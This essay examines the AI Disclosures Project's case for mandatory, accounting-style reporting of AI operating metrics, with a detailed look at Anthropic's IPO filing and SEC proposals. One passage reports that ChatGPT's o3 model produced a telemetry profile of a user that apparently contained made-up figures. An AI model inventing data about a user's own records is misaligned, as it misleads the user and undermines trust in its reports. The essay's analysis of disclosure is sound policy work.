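# The AI Disclosures Project's case for mandatory reporting of AI operating metrics

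## Why the project wants AI reporting modelled on accounting

The AI Disclosures Project is a small research and policy group that wants AI companies to report, regularly and in a common format, the operating metrics they already use to run their systems. An operating metric is a non-financial number that a firm tracks to run its business, such as how many people use a product, how heavily they use it, or how often it produces harmful output. The project's two directors want this reporting to be modelled on company accounts. In the United States, firms that sell shares to the public must report their finances on a fixed schedule under common rules, and outside auditors check the reports.

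Tim O'Reilly, founder and chief executive of the technical publisher O'Reilly Media, and the economist Ilan Strauss had both worked at University College London with the economist Mariana Mazzucato. They studied "algorithmic attention rents", the extra profit that a platform such as Google or Amazon can extract by controlling what its users see. O'Reilly traces the project back to that work in *The Missing Mechanisms of the Agentic Economy*, an essay that O'Reilly Media published in March 2026. He says Google and Amazon built search systems that used hundreds of signals to find the best match for a query, and years later began putting inferior paid results on top. Social media companies changed in a similar way when they began to optimize for engagement. Outsiders can find the turning point in the financial results, he argues, but they cannot see the changes in operating metrics behind it.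 He and Strauss hoped to make AI companies' metrics public before the same thing happened again.

They began work in early 2024, and the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), a non-profit in New York, announced the project as its newest programme that July. The Omidyar Network, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded it at the start. On his personal website, Strauss lists the Omidyar grant as $250,000 and the McGovern grant as $150,000, but gives no figure for Sloan. The project's host has since changed. Strauss lists his SSRC post as ending in 2026, and the project's donor page, *Be a part of our mission*, names another non-profit, Code for Science & Society, as its fiscal sponsor, the body that receives donations on its behalf.

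### The argument of June 2023

A year before the project's launch, O'Reilly (2023) proposed in *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* that AI regulation should begin with compulsory disclosure. He said regulators could not compare one firm with another, or a firm's present conduct with its past. Dozens of organizations had published AI principles such as "Avoid unfair bias", but these gave no detail about, for example, what a company does when its face recognition is less accurate for some skin colours. More concrete information came out in research papers, on earnings calls or through whistleblowers, but not in any regular form. O'Reilly argued that financial regulation would have been impossible too if each company had reported its finances in its own way.

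O'Reilly then argued that the measurements already exist. AI developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, attack their own systems to find weaknesses, filter what the models produce, and collect large amounts of data on how people use them. A company that does these things has to keep track of whether they work, so regulators don't need to invent anything. O'Reilly thought it dangerous for them to try, because without operational detail from the firms they would write rules that sounded plausible but did not work.

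He therefore proposed that AI companies agree on a comprehensive set of operating metrics and a way of updating it, and report those metrics regularly to regulators and the public. Regulators would write down good practices as they emerged and require companies to follow them. He wanted the requirement to cover much smaller companies than financial reporting does, and not to be limited to quarterly and annual reports. He also cited with approval safety researcher Heather Frase's suggestion of a public ledger of incidents.

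The order of events in O'Reilly's plan is unclear. He writes that regulators should "start by formalizing and requiring detailed disclosure" of the methods firms already use, but also that the requirement should follow once best practices have developed. The most sensible reading is that he had two mandates in mind, an early one to disclose whatever a firm happens to measure and a later one to measure it in a standard way. Only the later mandate would resolve his original complaint, because under the early one regulators would learn a good deal about each firm but still be unable to compare them.

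### The institutions he wants to copy

O'Reilly chose accounting because its rules grew out of practice. Medieval merchants voluntarily developed bookkeeping to track their own trading ventures. In 1494, Luca Pacioli set out the double-entry method, which records every transaction in two accounts so that the totals must agree, according to *ISO/IEC 15944* (2025), a blog post on accounting standards.

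The rest of the history comes from one of the project's first essays, which O'Reilly (2025) reissued in *One Year Later* for its first anniversary. After the stock market crash of 1929, a private body, the American Institute of Accountants, proposed the term "generally accepted accounting principles" (GAAP) for a set of rules, drawn from existing business practice, that were meant to end widespread misrepresentation of companies' finances. Congress then passed the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which together required companies selling shares to the public to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and to report their financial condition truthfully, regularly and in a standard format. Congress left the exact contents of the reports to the accountants, who refined them through various organizations over the next decades. In 1973 a single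 non-profit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), took over the task. The SEC recognizes the FASB as the source of GAAP and does not define the principles itself.

Each part of this machinery has a counterpart in O'Reilly's plan.

| Task | Who does it in accounting | Proposed counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Make reporting compulsory | Congress, with the SEC as enforcer | Legislators, with a regulator equivalent to the SEC |
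| Identify who must report | The SEC, through registration | A register of AI systems |
| Define the contents of a report | The FASB, through GAAP | An independent body, through "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles" |
| Check that reports are true | Auditors with privileged access to the books | AI auditors, drawn from accounting firms and well beyond them |
| Act on the reports | Investors and lenders | Investors, regulators and the public |

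This model appeals for AI because legislators would not have to understand the technology in detail, and the standards body could revise a definition without a new statute. O'Reilly also emphasizes the last row. He borrows the term "regulatory markets" from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for a system in which government sets the duty to report and leaves most of the checking to others. In accounting, investors read the accounts and buy or short the shares, and banks and buyers of companies came to ask for the same statements before lending or buying. O'Reilly suspects that this kind of scrutiny would provide far more extensive oversight of AI than any central auditing agency could, but he reports no test of the idea.

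Registration is the part that O'Reilly and his collaborators worked out in most detail. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed that governments keep a register of models above a threshold of size and capability close to or slightly above that of OpenAI's GPT-4. Developers would have to describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model itself. Deceptive filings would bring penalties, including removal from the register. Deploying or using an unregistered model would become illegal, which would give customers a reason to ask for proof of registration. They compared this with the registration of companies, securities dealers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. They wanted no further duties at first, because they thought a government needs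 to know who is building what before it can target rules well. O'Reilly and Cuéllar later collaborated on *AI Model Registries* (2024), a longer report that recommends a central database of the most advanced models.

A register of this sort fits poorly with the accounting model. Developers would file with the government in confidence, but company accounts are useful because anyone can read them. The threshold would cover only the largest models, although O'Reilly had wanted disclosure from much smaller firms. The filings would also describe the model as built, not how the company runs it from month to month. A government could use the register to find out whom to ask for metrics, but registration itself would not produce any.

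### Where the analogy strains

Accountants have a common unit, money. A merchant can put a price on things as different as a ship, a debt and a warehouse full of wool and add them up, which makes one firm's profit at least roughly comparable with another's. Accountants often disagree about how much an asset is worth, but they agree that the answer should be in dollars. AI metrics have no common unit, so a number of weekly users, an error rate and a share of blocked requests cannot be added together.

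Companies can measure even a single metric in different ways. Suppose two companies each report that 0.1% of their chatbot's answers were harmful, but one divides by all answers and the other by answers to risky questions only, and only one of them counts bad medical advice as harm. The matching figures would mean different things, leaving a reader worse off than with no figures at all. A standards body could settle such points one by one, as the FASB does for revenue, but it would have to do so separately for every metric, and again whenever the products changed.

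Accounting also had more than four centuries to develop between Pacioli's book and the Securities Act. But by O'Reilly's account the standards were still far from finished in 1933, and the FASB arrived forty years after the law, so a legislature could require AI reports before anyone had perfected them. Congress could, however, count on a large profession that already knew how to draw up a balance sheet. AI has no comparable group trained to produce the same metric in the same way.

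Financial reports also have an agreed purpose, which is to give investors what they need to make decisions. O'Reilly (2025), in *Disclosures. I do not think that word means what you think it means*, found no such agreement in AI, where every company follows slightly different rules, and he compared the situation to accounting in the 1920s. His example is persuasiveness, which AI developers currently treat in their disclosures as a risk to reduce. A company that depends on advertising would probably treat it as a selling point.

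That example weakens O'Reilly's plan more than he acknowledges. Investors punish a weak balance sheet because it threatens their money, but they might welcome a rise in persuasiveness, or any other trend that earns revenue while harming someone else. The SSRC gave this problem as a reason for the project, warning that companies may identify a risk and then under-invest in countering it. Market scrutiny may work as O'Reilly hopes for metrics that affect sales, lawsuits or reputation. The regulator would have to handle the rest, although O'Reilly intended its job to be light.

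A scheme that begins with what companies already track will also cover society-wide harms and irreversible decisions poorly. O'Reilly's 2023 essay cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who pointed out that harms to society at large need a longer view and broader measurement than companies usually attempt. O'Reilly agreed, and also accepted that some irreversible decisions, such as releasing small models that anyone can run on a laptop, may call for rules ahead of industry practice.

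O'Reilly complains that accounting standards never caught up with software companies, whose products are often free and whose value lies in intangibles that the accounts lump together. This is a fair argument for adding operating metrics to financial ones. It is also a reason for caution about modelling AI reporting on accounting, since in his view, even after decades, the standards still don't suit software companies.

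### The turn to protocols

The lack of a common language hindered the project almost from the start. In an August 2025 foreword to the reissued accounting essay, the project said it still believed in the idea, but "we didn't get very far initially" because it was hard to devise standard terms for so young a technology. In a March 2026 essay for O'Reilly Media, O'Reilly instead explained that governments had briefly had an appetite for regulating AI but lost it before the project could get operating metrics onto the agenda. Both explanations can be true, though the political one is more comfortable, because a new government can revive interest in regulation, while the lack of a unit of measurement would remain.

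O'Reilly had already become more cautious about timing. In his March 2025 essay, he called it "too early to standardize reporting of the operating metrics that guide AI systems", but he also wrote that the time to establish rules for disclosing them "is now". Presumably he meant that companies should start disclosing before anyone fixes the format, which is the same early mandate proposed in 2023.

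The project then turned to telemetry, the logs and measurements that running software records about itself, as a ready-made source of metrics. It also turned to protocols, the agreed rules by which computer systems exchange information. When a browser requests a web page, it sends the server its program type and the formats and languages it can accept, and the server sends back similar information. O'Reilly calls these exchanges functional disclosures. On this view, GAAP is also a protocol, though a slow one, through which companies communicate with auditors, banks and tax authorities.

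Protocols have a practical advantage over voluntary reports, which a company can skip without losing anything, because a browser has to follow the web's protocol to load a page. In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) applied this idea to the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from the AI company Anthropic that AI applications use to request data and actions from outside services. They counted well over 5,000 services using it by July 2025, and argued that such protocols could stop large companies from locking users in, provided those companies open up the data they hold.

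But a protocol discloses only what two systems need to deal with each other. The messages a browser sends to connect to a server don't reveal what the search company is optimizing for. The project began because firms keep such internal metrics secret, and the metrics will stay inside the firm unless someone writes them into the protocol. No company needs a rival's rate of harmful answers to complete a transaction. The turn to protocols makes sense as a way to open markets, but it would leave most of the original problem in place if it replaced the reports O'Reilly asked for in 2023.

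The project's output has shifted in the same way. *Year One* (Strauss, 2025) lists studies of copyrighted training data and of how AI search tools cite their sources, policy papers on protocols, and a submission on European platform law. *Open, Participatory, Governable AI Markets*, a 2026 version of the project's website, keeps the comparison with accounting but describes protocols as "a type of disclosure" and is mostly about market design. In spring 2026, the project gathered twenty experts at Bellagio in Italy for a programme on payment for content, attribution and standards for AI agents.

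The project has not entirely dropped its call for compulsory reporting, and since October 2025 Strauss and O'Reilly have also pressed for it through the SEC's existing rules. But by mid-2026 the project had not published a complete standard, meaning a set of defined metrics and a reporting schedule that a company could follow and an auditor could check. *MCP in Practice* (Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the more concrete proposals. It recommends that widely used services on Anthropic's protocol publish their usage statistics, rate limits, refusals of access and dependencies on other software. The recommendation covers the services that connect to AI models, but not the companies that make the models.

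## Which operating metrics firms would report

The project has no finished standard, but *Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist* (2025) sets out a rule for choosing metrics and a draft list for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The post dates from December, when Anthropic was exploring a sale of shares to the public.

The project wants companies to publish the numbers their managers use to divide money and staff among lines of business and to judge how each is doing. This rule comes from segment reporting, in which a company breaks down its accounts by line of business. If Anthropic's executives look at weekly use of Claude Code, its programming tool, before deciding how much computing power to give it, Anthropic would have to report weekly use.

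A company could hardly complain that a number its managers already use is costly to collect or irrelevant to the business. But managers at different companies use different numbers, so the rule would do little to enable the comparisons O'Reilly wanted in 2023. Outsiders also can't tell which metrics the rule covers, because only the company knows what its managers look at. The project's own list is partly a guess. The project writes that Anthropic's internal metrics "probably cover things like API usage, model performance, safety incidents".

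The idea behind the rule predates the project. Users often pay nothing on the platforms that O'Reilly and Strauss studied with Mazzucato, so outsiders learn little from prices. The algorithms are optimized for other quantities that serve the company's commercial aims, such as time spent on the site. The researchers therefore called for a "monetization narrative" in each company's Form 10-K, the annual report that US public companies file with the SEC. Each company would explain how it turns users' data, attention and activity into revenue, and what its algorithms optimize for.

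Many of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use, so its revenue follows usage much more closely than a free search engine's does. The platform research applies better to a chatbot that carries advertising than to Anthropic today. The project makes its case here mostly as a precaution, because it expects AI companies to come under immense pressure to make more money from their users and suppliers.

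### The list for Anthropic

The project's list has two groups of numbers and a written account. Several of the numbers concern the API, which customers' software uses to send requests to Claude.

| Group | Metric | What a reader could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | Monthly active API users and enterprise customers | Whether growth comes from new customers or from higher spending by old ones |
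| Usage | Number of API calls and its growth | How demand is changing, apart from changes in price |
| Usage | Split of usage by model size and capability | Whether customers are moving to cheaper models |
| Usage | Split of usage by region | Where the company depends on foreign markets and laws |
| Usage | Apps built on Claude and integration partners | How many other businesses a price rise or an outage would hit |
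| Safety and performance | Refusal rate | How often Claude turns a request down |
| Safety and performance | Jailbreak attempts | How often users try to trick Claude past its safeguards |
| Safety and performance | Harmful output incidents | How often the safeguards fail |
| Safety and performance | Benchmark results over time | Whether the models are getting better or worse |
| Safety and performance | Reliability and uptime | Whether customers can depend on the service |

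The safety metrics would be hard to interpret separately. A rising refusal rate could mean that more people are asking for dangerous things, or that Anthropic has made Claude refuse more harmless requests. A count of jailbreak attempts reflects users' behavior more than the model's unless the company also reports how many succeeded.

The project wants Anthropic's written account, the monetization narrative, to cover three things. The first is what the company rewards during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later stages of training, in which developers push a model towards the behaviour they prefer. Investors should know if Anthropic trained Claude to prolong conversations or set its safety filters partly to keep customers happy. The second is how Anthropic earns money from the businesses around Claude, including any preference partners get when Claude chooses which outside tool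 to use or which search result to show. The third is indirect gains, such as user data that improves future models.

The statement of what a company was aiming for is the part of the list closest to the problem that started the project. Longer conversations could mean that Claude is doing harder work or that it is wasting people's time, and this statement might help distinguish the two, which a usage figure can't do. It is also the easiest part to answer with empty statements. A company could write that it optimizes for helpfulness, and an auditor would have no way to fault it. The narrative would need to name the measures the company uses in training, so that someone with access could check.

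### Where the numbers would come from

Strauss proposes basing disclosures on telemetry. *OpenAI's Telemetry* (2025), his post for the project's newsletter, Asimov's Addendum, divides telemetry into logs, traces and metrics. A log records events, such as which content filter a conversation triggered, the kind of violation and how the system responded. A trace follows one request through the system. For a question about the week's news in quantum computing, a trace might show the system splitting the question into two web searches, removing duplicate sources, ranking the rest and writing an answer with citations. A metric is a measurement of the system's performance, such as the share of answers that contain invented facts.

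Strauss thinks regulators should care about telemetry because they can use it to see which safeguards are operating, not just which ones a company has promised. He also thinks companies reveal their priorities by what they choose to track. He compares them to airlines, which track how many seats they fill. A chatbot company that tracks how long conversations last might later optimize for it. An auditor could also recalculate a published metric from the logs, which is probably telemetry's greatest advantage over a company's own summary.

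Strauss then asked ChatGPT for his own telemetry. OpenAI's o3 model produced a detailed profile, including a count of 24 active days. He also exported his conversation data from ChatGPT and calculated the figures himself. He found 29 active days and 495 messages over a 30-day period, about 17 messages per active day. Most of his other results also differed from ChatGPT's.

Some of those differences may be due to definitions. ChatGPT reported a median session of 14 replies, while Strauss found about three user messages in a typical session. But he began a new session after every one-hour gap, and ChatGPT may not have. Definitions are less likely to explain five missing days. Strauss concluded that the model probably had no access to his telemetry and had made up at least some of the figures.

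One user's check can show that a chatbot's account of its own records is unreliable and that users can calculate some metrics themselves. Strauss never saw OpenAI's internal figures, so his check can't show that they are wrong. The export contained raw conversations, not the statistics OpenAI calculates from them, so he also didn't learn what the company tracks, which is the information the selection rule depends on.

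### One set of logs, two error rates

Even with perfect logs, firms can report very different rates depending on what they divide by. If Firm A and Firm B each handle 1 million conversations containing 8 million messages, and each finds 120 harmful outputs, Firm A can divide by conversations and report a rate of 0.012%, while Firm B can divide by messages and report 0.0015%. Firm B would look eight times safer, although the two systems performed identically.

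The choice of denominator can reverse a trend. Suppose that the next year each firm still has 1 million conversations, but they are twice as long, for a total of 16 million messages, and each firm finds 180 harmful outputs. Firm A's rate per conversation rises by half, to 0.018%, while Firm B's rate per message falls by a quarter, to about 0.0011%. Both firms would be following the selection rule, as long as their managers use those rates.

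The simplest remedy is for firms to publish their counts of harmful outputs, conversations and messages, so readers can calculate the rate per conversation or per message. The firms would still need to agree on what counts as harmful and how thoroughly to check for it. A firm that reviews 1% of its conversations will find fewer harmful outputs than one that reviews them all.

### What Anthropic disclosed when it went public

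The project could compare its list with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the SEC before first selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, still left the price range and number of shares blank, so Anthropic must have filed those details later. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares began trading on 19 November and closed 17% above that price that day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

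Anthropic disclosed a good deal about its customers, mostly about the revenue they bring in. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 had each brought in more than $10 million. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. These figures partly answer the project's question about enterprise customers, and the top five's share of revenue is arguably more useful to an investor than a count of active users.

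One disclosure comes close to a safety metric. Anthropic said that 5% to 7% of its revenue over those nine months came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some outside experts told Axios they suspect much of it was distillation, in which someone queries a model a huge number of times to train another one. The figure measures how much income depends on misuse rather than how much harm the misuse does, so a customer who spends heavily to copy the model counts for far more than one who spends a few cents on help with a weapon.

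Anthropic also disclosed a conclusion from its internal estimates. According to Rijo, the company warns in the amendment's risk factors that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress, which could trigger extra safety rules. Securities filings can evidently lead companies to disclose safety information when it might affect their business.

Missing information in a first filing doesn't prove that a company is hiding it. Some readers accused Anthropic of hiding its third-quarter results, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company hadn't had time to prepare them to the required standard and would add them in the next amendment. Anthropic did so five days later.

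### The two gaps the directors found

Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) responded to the amendment the next day with *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, which identified two gaps, one concerning Anthropic's dealings with cloud companies and the other concerning the economics of its computing.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, invest in it, compete with it and resell Claude to their cloud customers. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through their marketplaces. Yet Strauss and O'Reilly found no company-by-company breakdown of what Anthropic pays them or the revenue each brings in. Investors therefore can't tell how much of the revenue from Amazon's marketplace, for example, goes back to Amazon for computing power.

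Anthropic did disclose some of its future obligations to individual companies. It has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud division through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), and Rijo puts its commitment to Google's cloud at about $121.3 billion. But these multi-year commitments don't show how much Anthropic pays each company now.

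Strauss and O'Reilly also objected that Anthropic had not filed its contracts to buy computing power from these companies, although SEC rules require disclosure of contracts on which a business substantially depends. The 33 exhibits it did file included five financing agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip company Broadcom (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The project's December prediction that the existing rules "should cover the multi-billion circular deals" was only partly right.

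Anthropic bills most of its usage-based sales by the token, a small piece of text or other data that a model processes. Strauss and O'Reilly found no figures in the filing for three measures of computing economics: the number of tokens processed for customers, revenue per token, and cost per token. Anthropic also does not report how much of its contracted computing capacity is available or in use.

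The AI Disclosures Project compares Anthropic to an airline that leases its aircraft and must pay for them whether or not the seats are full. Anthropic typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue grew by 144% and its computing costs by 64%, and it made an operating profit of $974 million. In the third quarter, revenue grew by 47% and computing costs by 77%, and it made an operating loss of $567 million. Without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. But it also spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing. Figures for capacity in use would help investors judge whether Anthropic was short of computing power for good commercial reasons or because it had planned badly.

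Changes in accounting make operating metrics more useful. Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a service and record the expense as capacity became available. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that it increasingly leases equipment, including $161 billion of five-year leases with Broadcom, and spreads the cost over time. This can change reported profit even if the machines process the same number of tokens.

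### Is a token like a barrel of oil?

The SEC already requires oil and gas producers to report how much they extract, the average price they receive and their average production cost, all under common definitions. Strauss and O'Reilly want reporting for advanced AI to follow this model, with a common definition of a token.

That definition would have to account for changes in the unit itself. A barrel is a fixed volume, but a company can change how its models divide text into tokens. According to Anthropic's pricing page, as quoted in *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a guide for investors, the method used from Claude 4.7 onwards produces about 30% more tokens for the same text. A customer who sent the same documents would appear to be using about 30% more. If the cost of processing those documents stayed the same, the cost per token would appear to fall by about 23%.

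Average revenue per token could also mislead because companies charge different prices for different types of token. The guide lists Claude Fable 5.1 at $50 per million tokens of output, $10 per million of input and 25 cents per million of stored input that the system reuses. A shift towards reused input could sharply lower the average without any cut in prices. Companies would need to report each type separately and restate old figures whenever they changed how they divide text into tokens.

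Azhar (2026) argues in *What Anthropic is really listing* that treating Anthropic as a seller of ever-cheaper tokens misses the value of what its models can create, such as software and scientific discoveries. He has a point about valuation, since a better model might finish a job in fewer tokens and be worth more. But token figures would help test his view, because if he is right, customers should keep paying well for the work even as the price of basic text generation falls.

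The directors asked the SEC to use its power to request more information from Anthropic before the sale. They think that existing rules could largely close the gap on cloud companies, but that the gap on tokens and computing calls for standard disclosures specific to the AI industry. This is a change from December, when the project wrote that much of what Anthropic should disclose was already compulsory and that "no new rules are needed". The token proposal also departs from the selection rule, because every company would report the same metrics whether or not its managers used them. The oil and gas model is better for comparing companies.

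Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, wanted the SEC to go further and stop the sale, citing 2026 results that nobody had formally audited and nearly $900 billion in spending commitments. The sale went ahead sixteen days after the directors' article. Buyers may have been willing to do without the missing figures, so the rise in the share price doesn't show that the disclosures were good enough.

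Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and an independent trust chooses four of the seven directors. Strauss and O'Reilly say this strengthens the case for disclosure. It also weakens the shareholder pressure that disclosure relies on, because ordinary shareholders who dislike what they read can sell their shares but can't outvote the founders.

Neither of the gaps the directors highlighted concerns refusal rates, harmful outputs or what Anthropic trains Claude to optimize for, which were the most distinctive items on the December list. The directors probably had better odds with the SEC by asking for revenue and cost figures, but getting those figures would leave the project's original question unanswered.

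### Secrecy, gaming and unmeasured harm

O'Reilly listed trade secrets among the reasons companies give for disclosing little, and called the result unacceptable. The secrecy argument is weak for some metrics, because a rival would learn almost nothing useful from Claude's uptime or the number of harmful outputs. Cost per token is more sensitive, because a rival could use it to work out how far Anthropic can afford to cut its prices. Oil producers publish their costs, but a world market largely sets their prices. Details of what a company rewards in training may be even more sensitive, and they are central to the monetization narrative.

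An SEC rule already lets companies withhold contract terms that they treat as confidential and that are not material, meaning a reasonable investor would not consider them important. Rijo found that Anthropic had used this rule to black out the prices of chip systems, the revenue targets attached to Google's funding and the units of capacity behind Amazon's funding. A company could make similar claims about many operating metrics. Strauss has suggested giving outsiders secure, limited access to telemetry. This would protect secrets, but the public would not see the numbers.

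Publication also gives companies a reason to improve the number instead of the thing it measures. A company could reduce its count of harmful outputs by looking for them less, or lower its refusal rate by answering requests it should refuse. The project recalls Elon Musk's argument that fake accounts had inflated Twitter's user numbers. The selection rule offers some protection, since managers who distort a metric they rely on will mislead themselves. But they could keep an accurate version for internal use and publish a flattering one, or stop tracking an embarrassing metric. An auditor with access to the logs could catch the flattering version but could not audit a metric the company had stopped collecting, so a workable standard would have to require a few safety measurements from every company.

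The same problem underlies Narayanan's objection about society-wide harms, which companies may never have measured. O'Reilly answered in 2023 that such harms are hard to foresee. He asked whether pausing the assembly line in 1908 would have helped anyone anticipate the social changes that mass production brought, and concluded that compulsory transparency was better than trying to prevent every imagined harm. This is a reasonable argument against a pause, but it doesn't support the selection rule, because if nobody can predict which harms will matter, there is little reason to trust that companies are already measuring them.

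Anthropic's filing gives some support to the objection. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complained that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. Usage metrics could help a little, because outside researchers could compare data on where and how people use AI with their own data on jobs or schools. O'Reilly's 2023 essay also makes a more ambitious proposal than the selection rule, which is that companies should design metrics explicitly aimed at good outcomes for society and report how far they achieve those outcomes.

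Anthropic may have less excuse than most companies for not trying to measure its effects on people. As a public benefit corporation, it must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Its managers can't do that well without some measure of those effects, and the project's rule would require the company to publish any measure they used.

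## How securities law would make reporting compulsory

Anthropic could largely choose which operating metrics to put in its filing, because the SEC has no list of metrics that AI companies must report. The working paper *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, October 2025) proposes to narrow that choice by extending rules that already bind US public companies. It is the project's main plan for making reporting compulsory.

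The plan depends on materiality. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may not happen, a company considers both how likely it is and how large its effect would be. No fixed percentage of profit determines materiality, and a small sum can be material if, for example, it hides an unlawful transaction.

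### The five steps

The SEC would start with a guidance note giving examples of material AI incidents. Strauss and colleagues suggest widespread model failures, major outages, errors that a company must correct for many customers, and the loss of another company's model that a product depends on. Such guidance isn't binding, but it strongly influences what companies file.

The SEC would then add an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K, the report that a company files when something significant happens between its regular reports. A company would have to report a model change or failure only if it meaningfully affected the company's operations, customers, legal compliance or financial results.

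Form 10-K would gain a permanent section on AI. Each year a company would explain where it uses AI and why, who is accountable for it, how it tests and monitors its systems, and which outside models, data sources or cloud companies it relies on. Machine-readable tags would help analysts compare companies.

As a fourth step, Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to keep bringing cases over fraud and "AI-washing", in which a company exaggerates its use of AI. They say prosecutions have improved disclosure about cryptocurrency and cybersecurity.

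The last step would extend regular reporting to large private companies, which already have to obey the SEC's rules against fraud. Before 2012, a company generally had to start reporting once it had 500 shareholders of record. The 2012 JOBS Act raised the limit to 2,000, or 500 who are not "accredited", meaning wealthy or high-earning enough to invest privately. Employees paid in shares don't count, and a special purpose vehicle, a company set up to pool many investors' money, counts as one shareholder.

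Strauss and colleagues would count the investors inside these vehicles and narrow the exemption for employees. They would also limit fundraising under Regulation D, which lets companies raise unlimited sums from accredited investors without reporting publicly. They suggest, for example, requiring a company to register once it has raised $1 billion over its lifetime or has 250 shareholders.

They describe this as reversing the JOBS Act, but 250 shareholders is half the limit that applied before the Act, and the $1 billion cap would be new. Congress would have to restore the old shareholder limit, but the SEC could probably tighten Regulation D itself because it is the SEC's own rule.

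In October 2025, Strauss and colleagues listed OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Databricks and Perplexity among the important AI companies that were still private. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 without any change to the JOBS Act. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were already public. The first four steps would therefore already reach several leading developers, but without the fifth, a private company could largely choose when they applied to it.

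### The cybersecurity precedent

The proposed 8-K item and 10-K section copy a cybersecurity rule that the SEC adopted in July 2023 (SEC, 2023). That rule added Item 1.05 to Form 8-K, for material cybersecurity incidents, and Item 106 to Regulation S-K, the SEC's general rules on what filings must contain. Item 106 requires companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risks. The rule followed SEC staff guidance in 2011 and a formal SEC statement in 2018.

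Strauss and colleagues write that a company must report a material incident within four business days. Those four days start when the company determines that the incident is material, not when the attack occurs, as Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Finalizes Cyber Rules for Public Companies* explains. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident, but has no fixed deadline for it.

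Strauss and colleagues think the rule "seems to have worked". They say companies now disclose incidents much faster and more comparably, appear to spend more on the problem, and adapted easily. The only source they cite is the rule itself, which can't show what happened after the SEC adopted it. A better test would compare how long companies took to disclose attacks before and after 2023, or count the attacks that came to light in some other way.

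The banking industry, at least, considers the rule a burden. In April 2026, five trade associations used SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) to ask the SEC to repeal or sharply narrow both items. They argue that Item 106 gives too much weight to a single risk, according to a summary on the legal blog freewritings.law. The associations represent companies that have to comply, so their letter is poor evidence about whether investors benefit. But they could make the same complaint about a permanent AI section.

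### One incident from start to finish

Suppose a listed lender that makes $80 million a year in profit uses an AI model to set interest rates. After an update, the model starts to underestimate the risk of some borrowers. The first sign is a rise in the share of customers who accept a loan offer, from the usual 40% to 52% over two weeks. Under the proposed guidance, a statistically significant departure from the normal level would prompt the company to investigate, but would not by itself make the event material.

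Three weeks later, the company's staff have found 20,000 loans, averaging $15,000, with interest rates two percentage points too low. The company will lose about $6 million of interest on this $300 million of loans in the first year, or 7.5% of annual profit, not counting any extra defaults. On a Monday, the company decides that a reasonable investor would want to know about the failure. It must file its 8-K by Friday, describing the failure and its likely cost. In its next 10-K, it explains how it tests updates, who approves them and what it has changed.

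Investors would learn of the failure more than five weeks after the metric began to move, and only the last few days of that delay would have a fixed limit. They might never see the metric itself, because the project wants companies to use their operating metrics as internal alarms, an idea it first set out in the Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025). The suggested metrics include credit approvals, loan losses, harmful outputs and successful jailbreaks. A chatbot company could see its rate of harmful outputs double, decide that the change was not material, and publish nothing.

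This differs greatly from the regular, comparable metrics that O'Reilly asked for in 2023. The SEC could fix this by requiring a table of defined metrics in the new 10-K section, but as the working paper describes that section, companies would only have to explain their strategy, governance, risks and dependencies.

### The evidence for a disclosure gap

To show that companies disclose too little, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks that 1,741 companies filed between 1 November 2022 and 18 September 2025. They used GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI language model, to classify the tone of the 7,440 filings from which they could extract enough text. It labelled 4,952 (66.6%) positive, 1,367 (18.4%) negative and 1,121 (15.1%) neutral. Most filings concerned commercial matters, such as partnerships and computing contracts, and safety rarely came up.

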